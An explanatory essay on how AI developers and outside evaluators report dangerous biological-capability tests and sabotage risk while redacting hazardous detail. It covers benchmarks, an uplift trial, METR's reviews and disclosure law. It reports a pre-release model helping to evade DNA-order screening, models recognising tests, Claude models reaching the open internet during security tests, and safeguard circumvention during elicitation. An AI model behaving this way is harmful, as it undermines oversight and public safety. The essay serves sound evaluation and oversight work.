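*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), written by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and research institutes, made an early case for such tests. It called on developers to test models for nine dangerous abilities and report the results to outsiders. One of the nine is helping people acquire weapons, for example by giving actionable instructions for building a biological weapon. The paper also warned that work on evaluations could cause unintended harm. When a model passes a biological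 weapons test of this kind, the testers are left with instructions that they have to keep secret.

A developer therefore can't simply print what the model wrote. It can publish test scores, results on harmless tasks, trials with human volunteers, examples with passages removed, or accounts of how people have tried to misuse the model.

### Scores against human experts

Many model reports give the model's score on a fixed set of questions, called a *benchmark*, next to the score of human experts. Testers have reason to keep the questions private, because some are hazardous in themselves and because a later model might learn published answers in training and get a high score without the underlying skill.

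SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, examined GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the model's score on the Virology Capabilities Test as about 61 percent, against an expert baseline of 21.6 percent. The score is good evidence that the model answers difficult questions about laboratory virology better than most specialists do. It reveals almost nothing about technique because it doesn't include the answers, although an attacker does learn that the model is worth asking.

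The comparison with experts can mislead in both directions. An expert score of about 22 percent might mean the questions are so specialized that most virologists can answer only a few. But if the experts had too little time or no reason to try hard, the comparison would exaggerate the model's ability. The comparison also becomes less useful once every leading model outscores the experts. When SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it already exceeded all the expert scores on SecureBio's knowledge tests, so readers learn more from changes between models than from hearing that a later model also beats the experts. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three points higher than GPT-6 Astra in virology but lower on two other tests, and SecureBio concluded there had been no distinct jump in biological ability.

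A model's score also depends on how testers count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 questions and answers 36 of the remaining 60 correctly. Its score is 36 percent if testers count refusals as failures and 60 percent if they leave them out. SecureBio leaves them out, so its scores measure how accurate the model is when it answers, not how much help an ordinary user would get. Leaving refusals out can also distort the result if the model mainly refuses the hardest questions.

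### What a model report should contain

Readers can allow for these problems only if the report describes the test. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, published in August 2025, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues found that many reports leave out basic details, and proposed a standard for what to include. They consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The first version of STREAM ("A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports") covers benchmarks on chemical and biological risks and has 28 criteria in six groups.

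| Group | Criteria | What the report should explain | What the developer may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | Which threat the test is about, which scores would settle the matter, and a sample question with an answer | Much of the sample question and answer |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | 9 | How many questions there were, who wrote the answer key, and who or what graded the answers | Parts of an automated grader's instructions, and the identity of human graders |
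| Model elicitation | 3 | Which version the testers used, which safeguards were on, and how they got the best performance | Ways around the safeguards and other sensitive elicitation details |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical or best scores, their uncertainty, and results under other conditions | No specific allowance |
| Baseline performance | 5 | How human experts did and under what conditions, or what else to compare the score with | No specific allowance |
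| Results interpretation | 5 | What the developer concluded, what would have changed its mind, and who disagreed | Sensitive details of a disagreement |

Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list of requirements for full credit. A report gets 1 point if it meets the full list, 0.5 if it meets the whole minimum but not the full list, and 0 otherwise. McCaslin and colleagues think that a report that falls short on any criterion doesn't give outsiders enough information to scrutinize the evaluations properly.

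The grades measure only the quality of the reporting, so a high grade is not evidence that the model is safe. A developer could get full marks for a badly designed test if it described the test well enough for readers to notice the flaws.

One criterion is that developers state in advance what the scores would mean. A "rule out" threshold is a score below which the model almost certainly lacks a dangerous ability, and a "rule in" threshold is a score above which it almost certainly has it. The two thresholds usually need different tests. Someone who fails an easy written test on road signs is probably not ready to drive, but if she passes, an examiner still has to watch her drive to find out whether she can.

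McCaslin and colleagues illustrate the use of thresholds with an invented multiple-choice test on laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60 percent. A model that scores below 60 percent probably can't give expert help, because choosing from a list is much easier than solving a problem in a real laboratory. A score of 60 percent or more is only minor evidence of danger, and the developer should then test further. McCaslin and colleagues also want developers to register thresholds with an outside party before testing, so that it is harder to change them after an awkward result. A threshold doesn't reveal any technique, so developers can publish it at very little risk.

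The standard also has a rule for hazardous details, such as information on how to acquire weapons or complete a critical step in an attack. A developer can omit them without losing marks if it confirms in the report that it gave them to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and includes that party's attestation. (How well attestation works in practice is a matter for the next section.)

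Even the text that McCaslin and colleagues offer as an example of good reporting contains a claim that readers can't check. The imaginary developer says it tested 12 threat scenarios internally but can't describe them in detail because of information hazards. The developer counts the results as important evidence that its model doesn't belong in a higher risk category. Readers would have to take this on trust unless someone independent had seen the tests.

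### A test question with the dangerous parts removed

STREAM asks for at least one sample question and answer from each test, and McCaslin and colleagues invented a redacted example to show that this is possible. The question, number BAM-23 in an imaginary test, asks for a protocol to enhance a trait of a pathogen. The example omits the names of the trait and the pathogen, most of the model's answer, and about 1,050 words of procedures.

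| What is left | What a reader can learn | What a reader can't judge |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a four-part plan, assuming access to a high-containment laboratory | The test requires long written answers, and the imagined user has expert facilities | Whether this change to this pathogen would be dangerous |
| A note that four protocol steps of about 600 words are missing | The model wrote a detailed plan and didn't refuse | Whether the steps are correct and would work |
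| A note that three containment procedures of about 450 words are missing | The model also dealt with safety | Whether the advice is already in a public manual |
| A statement that the question is in the 54th percentile for difficulty | It is about average for this test | Whether the test as a whole is hard |

The remaining text helps readers rule out some suspicions, such as that the test is a set of trivia questions or that the developer picked its hardest item to impress them. But a percentile only compares the question with others in the same test. If the whole test were easy, a question in the 54th percentile would be easy too, so readers need the experts' scores to judge how hard the test is.

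They also have to rely on the graders. The developer calls the answer "high-scoring", but a grader who has never done this kind of work might give high marks to a fluent plan that would fail at the first step. So under the standard, the developer should also report who the graders were, whether they knew which answers came from a model, and how often they agreed.

The example also shows how easily redaction can leak information. The placeholder in the question hides what kind of pathogen it is, but a placeholder in the answer reveals that it is a virus. That doesn't matter here because the item is invented, but in a real report someone would have to read all the remaining fragments together and consider what a specialist could infer from them.

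### Harmless tasks in place of harmful ones

Testers can avoid most redaction by choosing a proxy task. In one of SecureBio's tests, an AI agent must rebuild a published biological AI tool from the scientific papers that describe it. GPT-6.2 Astra scored between 77.9 and 106.6 percent, depending on the tool, and in some cases did better than the published version. This shows that the model can carry out long computational projects in biology. SecureBio can describe the task openly because the papers are already public.

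Success at a harmless task is evidence of danger only to the extent that the task requires the same skills as the harmful one. In interviews, people who run such studies told McCaslin and colleagues that a good proxy is hard to design and that its quality is hard to judge. Many were very doubtful about tasks that participants complete entirely on paper. A benign virus may also behave differently in the laboratory from a dangerous one.

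To convince readers that a proxy is realistic, an author has to explain how it resembles the harmful task. The most persuasive explanation would list the steps in making a weapon and note which are hardest and which the proxy covers. That list could help an attacker by identifying the hardest pieces of the puzzle that Lewis and colleagues describe. Authors may therefore have to describe the resemblance vaguely, which gives readers less reason to believe in it.

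### An uplift trial with 153 novices

A model that answers hard questions won't necessarily help a beginner who doesn't know what to ask. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether large language models (LLMs), the type of AI behind chatbots, help beginners in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to two groups. The 76 people in the internet group could use resources such as Google and YouTube. The 77 in the AI group could also use leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI models.

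The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours each. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the virus was harmless. The researchers gave them goals without protocols, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that also included irrelevant ones. The researchers mainly wanted to know how many would complete the core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The assessors didn't know which group a participant belonged to.

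| Result | AI group | Internet group | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.759 |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% | 0.059 |
| Completed cell culture, counting only regular attenders | 51 of 64 (79.7%) | 40 of 64 (62.5%) | 0.025 |

The P value is the probability of a result at least this favourable to the AI group if the models made no difference. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05, so the trial gives no sign that AI models helped novices finish the core sequence. The models may have helped with cell culture, where the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner.

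Hong and colleagues also found some sign that AI helped with individual steps. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, the AI group did better at 21. Pooling the data from all the tasks, they estimated that a novice with AI was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models might have lowered the success rate somewhat or more than doubled it. This estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had finished.

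With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a large effect, so its main result doesn't prove that the models gave no help. If ten people in the AI group had finished, against the same five in the internet group, the AI group's success rate would have been about twice the internet group's, but the P value would still have been about 0.14. The trial is better evidence against a huge effect, such as a model that lets most beginners produce a virus.

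The novices' difficulties help explain why models with good benchmark scores led to so little practical success. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task, and beginners would have had trouble noticing. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group became less convinced that the models had helped them, while the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped.

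The paper reveals little that an attacker could use, although its account of where beginners got stuck is the kind of practical detail Lewis and colleagues worried about. The greater risk is that readers will apply the result too widely, because a real attacker might be more determined than a paid student, work for longer than eight weeks or have a friend with laboratory experience.

The models that Hong and colleagues tested are also old by now. The results came out in February 2026 but covered models from the previous summer, and the virology scores on SecureBio's chart have kept rising since then. A trial like this is hard to fit into a release schedule. SecureBio received access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and delivered its final report 18 days later, four days before the release. An eight-week trial would have been less than half finished by the release. Developers who want evidence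 before they release a new model will therefore rely mostly on scores, even though scores are a poor guide to what a beginner can do.

### A safeguard that failed before release

In the same assessment, SecureBio also found a fault in the model's safeguards. Companies that sell synthetic DNA check orders for dangerous sequences, and one of SecureBio's tests measures whether an AI agent can get around these checks, a task the model should refuse. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers to block them. One version SecureBio tested had the biological classifiers disabled, so any refusal had to come from the model itself.

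Earlier pre-release models had refused every request under these conditions, but the first version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused only 2.1 percent. Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and then helped. SecureBio pointed out that someone could still apply that help to a harmful sequence. It sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. SecureBio made the fault public on 2 December, about two weeks after the release.

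The public summary is a good example of reporting a danger without the method. Readers learn which layer failed, how often, and that it passed the same test after the repair, but the summary contains no prompts and no way of evading the DNA checks. SecureBio could report privately to the one company able to fix the model, as the padlock hobbyist could write to the manufacturer. The public heard about the fault only after it had been repaired, so they had little use for the details.

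Versions with the full public safeguards refused every request in the assessment, so the 2.1 percent doesn't apply to any product that people could buy. But complete refusal on one test doesn't show that a model will refuse every dangerous request. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a broader test, on which that earlier model refused only 66 percent of high-risk prompts and answered 99 percent of the safe ones correctly.

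A refusal rate also doesn't measure ability. To measure ability, SecureBio used an unreleased version of GPT-6.2 Astra with no biological safeguards, which scored 69.8 percent at getting around the checks. GPT-6 Astra had scored 72.8 percent. These figures are themselves a hazard claim, because an attacker can learn from them that AI models are fairly good at getting around the checks. They may also give DNA companies a reason to improve their screening, but the companies would need more than a percentage to know what to change.

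### Accounts of real misuse

Tests can show what a model is able to do, but not whether anyone would use it for harm. Developers have some evidence about this because they can see part of what their users do. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* described five cases of biological research that the company found worrying. Anthropic believes no private company had published such evidence before.

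In one case, which closely resembles the research behind the H5N1 papers, a scientist spent several weeks using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to plan experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. In another, a research group wanted help with a grant application for work on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. In a third, a customer of a service that resold access to Claude had the model write a complete application in about an hour for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. The other two cases involved venoms and toxins.

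Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and said it was also withholding the specific agents and techniques. Its unusual reason was that the people involved are working scientists, it doesn't claim they meant any harm, and naming them could put them at risk. According to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, uncertainty about the scientists' aims was part of the reason. Anthropic did not withhold the agents completely, since it named chikungunya and identified the type of virus in two other cases.

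The company was more open about computer crime. ABC News' *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of AI* (2026) notes that the report includes snippets of malicious code and prompts. The cyber sections also list web domains and other traces that defenders can use to recognize the attackers. A list of planned virus experiments would be much less useful to most defenders.

These accounts are evidence that scientists with access to laboratories want to use leading AI models for dual-use research, and that some of them hide their location or purpose to do so. They are weaker evidence that the models made anything dangerous possible. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged that Claude's help was mainly clerical, partly because Anthropic's safeguards confined the scientist to its weakest models. In the chikungunya case, Anthropic's classifier blocked the original request, although Claude later helped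 edit some of the group's research outputs. Anthropic says the cases don't show that Claude's help created an imminent biological threat.

Readers also can't work out from five cases how common such use is, because Anthropic chose the most notable ones and can report only what it detects. More broadly, it found about 35 research efforts in 30 days of activity linked to hostile states, and most were ordinary civilian science. But outsiders can't read the conversations to check whether they agree with how Anthropic separated ordinary research from worrying research.

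Anthropic uses the cases to argue that companies should offer the most advanced biological capabilities only to trusted users, and should retain enough data to detect misuse. It therefore has a stake in how serious the cases look, so readers should be as cautious as with the source with a motive in the Bayes example. To its credit, the company included details that make the cases less alarming.

### Why a score depends on the elicitation

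A reader who knows a model's score still doesn't know how hard the testers tried to get a good performance out of it. McCaslin and colleagues use invented results for a single model to illustrate how much this effort can matter. The model scores 47.3 percent in the standard test, 52.6 percent with additional software to help it work through the problems, and 63.7 percent when the testers also give it more time and keep the best of five answers.

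These numbers don't come from the troubleshooting test, but suppose the same 60 percent threshold applied. A developer that reported only the standard test would then rule out a dangerous ability that it could not rule out using the most thorough test.

Keeping the best of several answers is enough to raise a model's score considerably. If a model has a 30 percent chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has about an 83 percent chance (1 − 0.7⁵) of solving it at least once in five attempts. The higher figure exaggerates the danger if the user can't recognize the correct attempt. Testers with an answer key can, and an expert might, but the beginners in Hong's trial often couldn't tell when a model was wrong.

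This can be put more exactly. Let S(e) be the score that a model gets with an elicitation method e. Its full ability is the highest S(e) that any realistic user could reach. Testers can try only some of the methods, so, apart from luck and grading errors, their best result is a minimum:

best score in the test ≤ highest score a realistic user could reach.

If a model scores above a "rule in" threshold, it has the ability, and readers can accept this without knowing the testers' prompts. They only need to know that the methods were realistic and that the prompts didn't give away the answers. But if the model scores below a "rule out" threshold, better prompts or methods could still have raised its score above it. Readers can't tell how likely this is unless they know what the testers tried. Withholding the methods therefore weakens a claim that a model is safe much more than a claim that it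 is dangerous.

Unfortunately, the elicitation may be the part that most needs to stay secret. An attacker would want the prompt that gets the best answer to a question about weapons, and a method that gets past the safeguards in a test may also work on the public version. Developers can more safely publish some details of the effort, such as the number of attempts, the time limits and the hours spent. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, a developer reports that its team spent 240 hours developing its methods, including 47 ways of getting the model to ignore its safeguards, without describing any of them.

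The number of hours spent testing is a weak substitute for the methods, because a team can spend 240 hours on bad ideas. Readers would learn more from how the score changed as the testers tried harder. If the last few weeks didn't raise the score, the testers may have been close to the model's limit. In the invented results above, the score rose from 47.3 to 63.7 percent and hadn't levelled off, so a cautious reader would expect a determined user to score higher.

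Even a score that has levelled off can understate what a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues listed the ability to recognise a test as dangerous, because a model could then behave differently while being tested. They also wanted evaluation to continue after release, partly because users may find ways of prompting a model that its developer never tried.

STREAM lets developers withhold sensitive elicitation details if a third party attests that the testers were thorough. When a developer reports that its model lacks a dangerous ability but keeps the elicitation secret, the attestation may be the best evidence readers have that the testers tried hard enough.

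## Who can check the part that is withheld?

In 2012 there was no working system for sharing the redacted details of the H5N1 papers. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, had one from the start. In it, Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and his co-authors reported that AI protein design tools could rewrite a known toxin so that the software DNA companies use to check orders often failed to recognize its gene. They did all the work on computers and didn't make the proteins. Before publishing, they worked with suppliers of the software on a fix. The improved software caught an average of about 97 percent of the redesigned proteins that looked most likely to work.

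Anyone can read the hazard claim and the results in the paper. The redesigned sequences and some of the code would help someone trying to get past the checks, so the researchers gave them to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva.

### How IBBIS judges a request

A scientist who wants the withheld material applies to IBBIS and gives her name, her institution and what she intends to do. Biosecurity experts then decide whether she is a genuine researcher with a relevant project. If they approve, she signs an agreement with confidentiality terms before she receives anything.

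IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by how hazardous they are, so a request can be approved for only part of the material. Someone testing whether their screening software catches the redesigned toxins needs the sequences but not the program that produced them. Someone who doubts the method has to justify a more dangerous request, because they need the program. Under the arrangement, IBBIS can also release material openly once it is no longer hazardous, and pass it to another organization if IBBIS closes.

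In the cases of the botulinum toxin and the 40,000 molecules, the scientists who made the claim also decided who could check it. Wittmann and his co-authors gave that decision to an organization with no obvious reason to protect their result.

The system is less good at predicting what applicants will do. An application shows who someone is and where she works, but the biodefence researcher whom the FBI suspected of sending the anthrax letters would have had excellent references. Experts may also find it harder to judge an applicant from a small laboratory they don't know. Demand is probably modest, because far fewer people need this data than needed the H5N1 details, so a system like this might not have coped with the demand in 2012.

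### What Anthropic removed, and who saw it

AI developers have mostly chosen a reviewer instead, who reads the full document and tells everyone else what they think of it. Anthropic (2025) tried this with a pilot report on sabotage, meaning harmful actions that an AI model takes on its own. Anthropic argued in the report that the risk from Claude Opus 4 was very low but not negligible.

Anthropic gave two grounds for redacting the public version. It removed text that it expected would directly increase the risk of misuse, and text that would reveal commercially sensitive information "to a degree not justified by any commensurate public benefit". To apply the second ground, Anthropic had to weigh its own interest against the public's.

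Anthropic showed all the text it had redacted to an internal team that looks for weaknesses in its safety arguments, to its technical employees more broadly, and to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. It asked the internal team and METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that METR received both the redacted and unredacted drafts, which allowed it to see exactly what was withheld from the public.

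Anthropic withheld more from the public than the marked redactions. It also gave METR some loosely organized documentation on how it had ruled out a more serious level of autonomous ability, and further details of how it trained its models. The public report mentions this material but doesn't include it or mark where it would have gone.

In February 2026, Anthropic gave the same two grounds for withholding text from its sabotage report on a later model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR saw five passages that the public version lacked. In a broader risk report the same month, Anthropic withheld an appendix and its title, so the contents page lists only "[Appendix redacted]". Because the appendix kept its number, outsiders can at least ask about it, which they couldn't do if the company had deleted it before numbering the rest.

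Anthropic's rules for these reports changed during 2026. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a framework for managing catastrophic risks, committed the company only to working towards a practice of public external review, as Zvi points out in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists further changes to the policy, including changes to the scope and transparency of redactions and to governance and review. The revised policy requires Anthropic to disclose that it has made redactions and allows it to divide the review of the unredacted text among several outside reviewers, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026).

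Dividing the review limits how much any one reviewer could leak. But if one reviewer reads that a safeguard covers all of a company's systems, and another reads about a system that was exempt, neither can notice the contradiction, because each has read only one of the two sections.

The policy also lets Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the company's directors, request an external review. The Trust had not requested one when the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. METR later reviewed two sections.

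### The missing incident

Anthropic left one incident out of the August report entirely. Readers know this partly because the company gave its own model, Claude Mythos 5, access to internal documents and asked it to review the report for omissions and excessive redaction.

The model's review called the report mostly candid but criticized one section as more reassuring than the full record justified. It added that omitting the most informative incident weakened the public record. *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that Anthropic published the review and called the criticism fair.

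Anthropic trained the model and chose which documents to give it, so the model is not an independent reviewer, and a favourable verdict from it would be weak evidence. Its criticism is more useful because it goes against the company's interest and gives readers more reason to suspect that something important was missing. Readers still can't judge whether the incident was too dangerous to describe or only unflattering.

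### What METR saw in each review

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, on terms that varied a good deal.

| Date of review | What METR saw | What METR reported about redaction |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts of the pilot report, and other material | Commented on Anthropic's redaction decisions |
| March 2026 | The Opus 4.6 sabotage report with five passages the public couldn't see, a draft of the internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions | Discussed the redactions made for the public version |
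| May 2026 | One section of the February risk report, additional non-public material, and some information from the March review | Found no specific redactions to assess, and didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave out other non-public evidence |
| 20 October 2026 | Only the internal version of the August risk report | Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but redacted nothing |
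| 5 November 2026 | A private version of the August report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions |

In March, METR reviewed two versions of Anthropic's sabotage risk report. *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* covers the version of 11 February, and a second review covers a revision that METR received on 3 March. METR (2026) said it expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the revision's content, and promised to review the report again if other changes affected its opinion. This promise matters because a review applies only to the text that the reviewer has read. A company that edits its report afterwards could publish a favourable review next to a document that nobody independent has checked.

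The May review best shows what a reviewer can add. METR reviewed a section in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR agreed with the conclusion but thought the published evidence was not enough to establish it. Part of that evidence was a survey of how staff used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

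METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. It was persuaded by evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. So no secret document settled the question, and a reader could follow most of METR's reasoning.

If METR had stated only that it agreed with Anthropic, readers would not have learned any of this. They need to know separately whether the reviewer accepts the conclusion and whether it thinks the public evidence supports that conclusion. If the reviewer accepts the conclusion but says the public evidence doesn't support it, an outsider who relies on the published report alone has good reason to remain unconvinced.

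But the May review didn't settle whether Anthropic had left out the right things. In the updated version, METR includes a paragraph on redaction decisions but doesn't judge whether Anthropic should have included the non-public evidence it had shared. A document can therefore omit a lot even when a reviewer correctly states that there were no redactions to assess.

### The right to stop a review

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclosed in October that Anthropic had the right to veto their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They made some minor changes in response to the company's feedback, but said that it had redacted nothing and that they hadn't changed any of their conclusions while it was checking the text. They also called the review relatively lightweight because they had worked only from the internal report.

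That statement is useful, but it can't fully remove the effect of a veto. Reviewers who know that a company can block them may soften their wording without being asked, and readers of a published review can't tell how many others the company blocked.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a competent reviewer wrongly approves a weak report 20 percent of the time. A company secretly hires three such reviewers, withholds any criticism and publishes one approval. If the reviewers make their mistakes independently, a weak report will get at least one approval about 49 percent of the time, since 1 − 0.8³ ≈ 0.49. Each reviewer is honest, but the published approval is much weaker evidence than it looks. Readers would find out if the company had to name its reviewers in advance and the reviewers were free to say that it had blocked their reviews.

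METR had already worked under a different rule for its first Frontier Risk Report, for which it tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It gave each company a private report. According to METR, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence appeared in the public report, but had no editorial control. Under this rule, a company can withhold evidence that supports a conclusion but cannot change the conclusion.

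Anthropic went further in October 2026. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools broadly comparable to what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams have. They can publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can redact certain categories of information, including customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built.

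METR can also describe those redactions in public and say whether it thinks they were justified. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a report by TechCrunch, describes METR's access as the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish without approval. Organizations in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

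The second important change is that staff can talk to the evaluators. Anthropic encourages its employees to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on similar risks. It had made a related agreement earlier, for an investigation of incidents in which Claude models reached the open internet during security tests. Anthropic promised METR access to records from beyond the period of the incidents and permitted employees to share confidential information. Employees may mention things that a reviewer would have little chance of discovering from only the documents a company selects.

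### Three levels of access to a model

Besides reading the full report, outside evaluators can check a developer by testing the model again. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access for them.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | When it might be suitable |
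|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: the evaluator sends questions and reads the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: the evaluator also sees some internal data, such as the probabilities behind the model's choice of words | Substantial | A model with significantly greater abilities |
| AL3 | White-box: the evaluator can examine all the internal workings and train the model further | Comprehensive | A very large jump in abilities, or a release that depends on the result |

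These levels matter most when a developer reports that it found nothing dangerous, because better elicitation might have raised the score. An evaluator who can only query the model may repeat the developer's test and miss the same ability. With white-box access, she can also train the model to make a serious attempt at the task, and a low score after that is more convincing. If she knows what the developer tried, she can spend her time on what it didn't try.

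Time also limits what evaluators can find. Charnock and colleagues found that some evaluators got no access before a release, while others had more than 20 working days. The testing company Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Even an evaluator with generous access can't design new tests, run them and track down errors in a few days.

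More access also spreads the dangerous part to more people. An evaluator who trains a model or studies its safeguards may learn how to get past them, and could leak or misuse what she learns. One who works for several developers might accidentally pass trade secrets between them. Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts, logs of who opened which file, and rooms where visitors read documents without taking them away. They also discuss software that would let an evaluator run tests on a model without holding a copy, but think it needs to become more efficient first.

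Their levels describe what an evaluator can examine but not what she is allowed to publish, which is the main difference between the bottom two tiers of Anthropic's system. An evaluator with full access and a strict confidentiality agreement may understand the danger very well, while the public learns nothing from her.

Evaluators who hold confidential material also have to protect it. METR (2026) describes automated alerts for suspicious activity, regular reviews of who has access, and security tests at least once a year. According to its list of updates for 2026, attackers stole a key that METR used to access public AI models and later probed its public systems, although METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

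### What the law requires

Until recently, a developer could decide for itself how to handle redactions. Three sets of rules now govern them, and each lets a developer remove some of the text it must publish.

| Rule | Reasons for removing text | Who can see the full text |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, US national security, or compliance with other laws | Nobody automatically, but the developer must keep it for five years |
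| New York's RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | Public safety, trade secrets, privacy, or information that other laws protect | The attorney general and the state's homeland security division, on request |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025 | Keeping safeguards effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information | The EU's AI Office |

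California's law is the most specific about what to tell the public. A developer that redacts a document must "describe the character and justification of the redaction" in the published version, but only as far as the reasons for the redaction allow. That exception makes sense when even a description would give something away, but a developer could also use it to justify a very vague description. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the five-year rule preserves the evidence in case the state's attorney general investigates such a statement.

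The New York bill gave officials more direct access. If they asked for a developer's safety protocol, the developer could withhold only what federal law required it to. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect in January 2027.

Companies that sign the voluntary EU code send their model reports to the AI Office unredacted, unless national security law requires redactions. They publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce serious risks. The code also calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term. Charnock and colleagues wrote their three levels partly to fill this gap.

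Regulators under the EU code therefore see more than METR did in some of its reviews, but the European public may see less than Anthropic already publishes. An official with the full text can order a company to fix a problem. She may not be able to tell a sceptical scientist what she has read, though, so he has little reason to treat her silence as confirmation.

### Is danger a convenient excuse?

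The main objection to all these arrangements is that a company can call information hazardous when it is only embarrassing or commercially valuable. Outsiders can't tell the difference because they can't read what was withheld.

Companies hardly need an excuse to hide trade secrets. Anthropic's 2025 report openly gave commercial sensitivity as a ground for redaction, and all three sets of rules allow it. But readers don't know which ground applies to which passage. Labelling each redaction as safety or commercial would usually reveal very little of what was withheld, and a reviewer with the full text could report whether the labels were accurate.

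None of the rules allows information to be withheld because it is embarrassing, and there is some evidence that Anthropic publishes things that embarrass it. The August report disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons weren't running on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 contractors used those platforms, and 133 million conversations passed through them. A setting intended for employees had switched off both the blocking and the record-keeping. Anthropic later used a model to search the conversations and picked out 1,197 as suspicious. People read 62 of those closely. Anthropic found no clear malicious use.

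The failure concerned biological weapons, so a company that used danger as a pretext for hiding its failures could easily have hidden this one. But readers can count only the embarrassments that a company discloses. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a generally favourable commentary, Zvi welcomed the new information on the assumption that Anthropic was "not silently omitting the worst of it".

The same failure also shows a limit of outside review. Anthropic published its February report while the classifiers were still off, and the report didn't describe those platforms as a source of risk. Even a reviewer who had read all the redacted text would have missed the problem, because Anthropic didn't know about it until April. Only someone free to examine the company's systems would have had a chance of finding it.

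The hardest case came in November 2026, after METR had spent about 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, using internal data and staff interviews. METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but it wrote that "some of the key findings that most informed our conclusions about risk were redacted" (quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The redactions also kept METR from giving more detailed estimates, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

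Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, admitted that "we redacted a lot" and that this made METR's work harder to check. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his explanation that the details were commercially sensitive, and that publishing them might give other developers a roadmap for going faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

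Both reasons are plausible, and they justify hiding the same text. Outsiders can't tell which one decided the matter, and labels wouldn't help, because both would be accurate. Anthropic also had a lot of money at stake, since it was planning to sell shares to the public later that month. That is a good reason to want someone else to judge the safety argument, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

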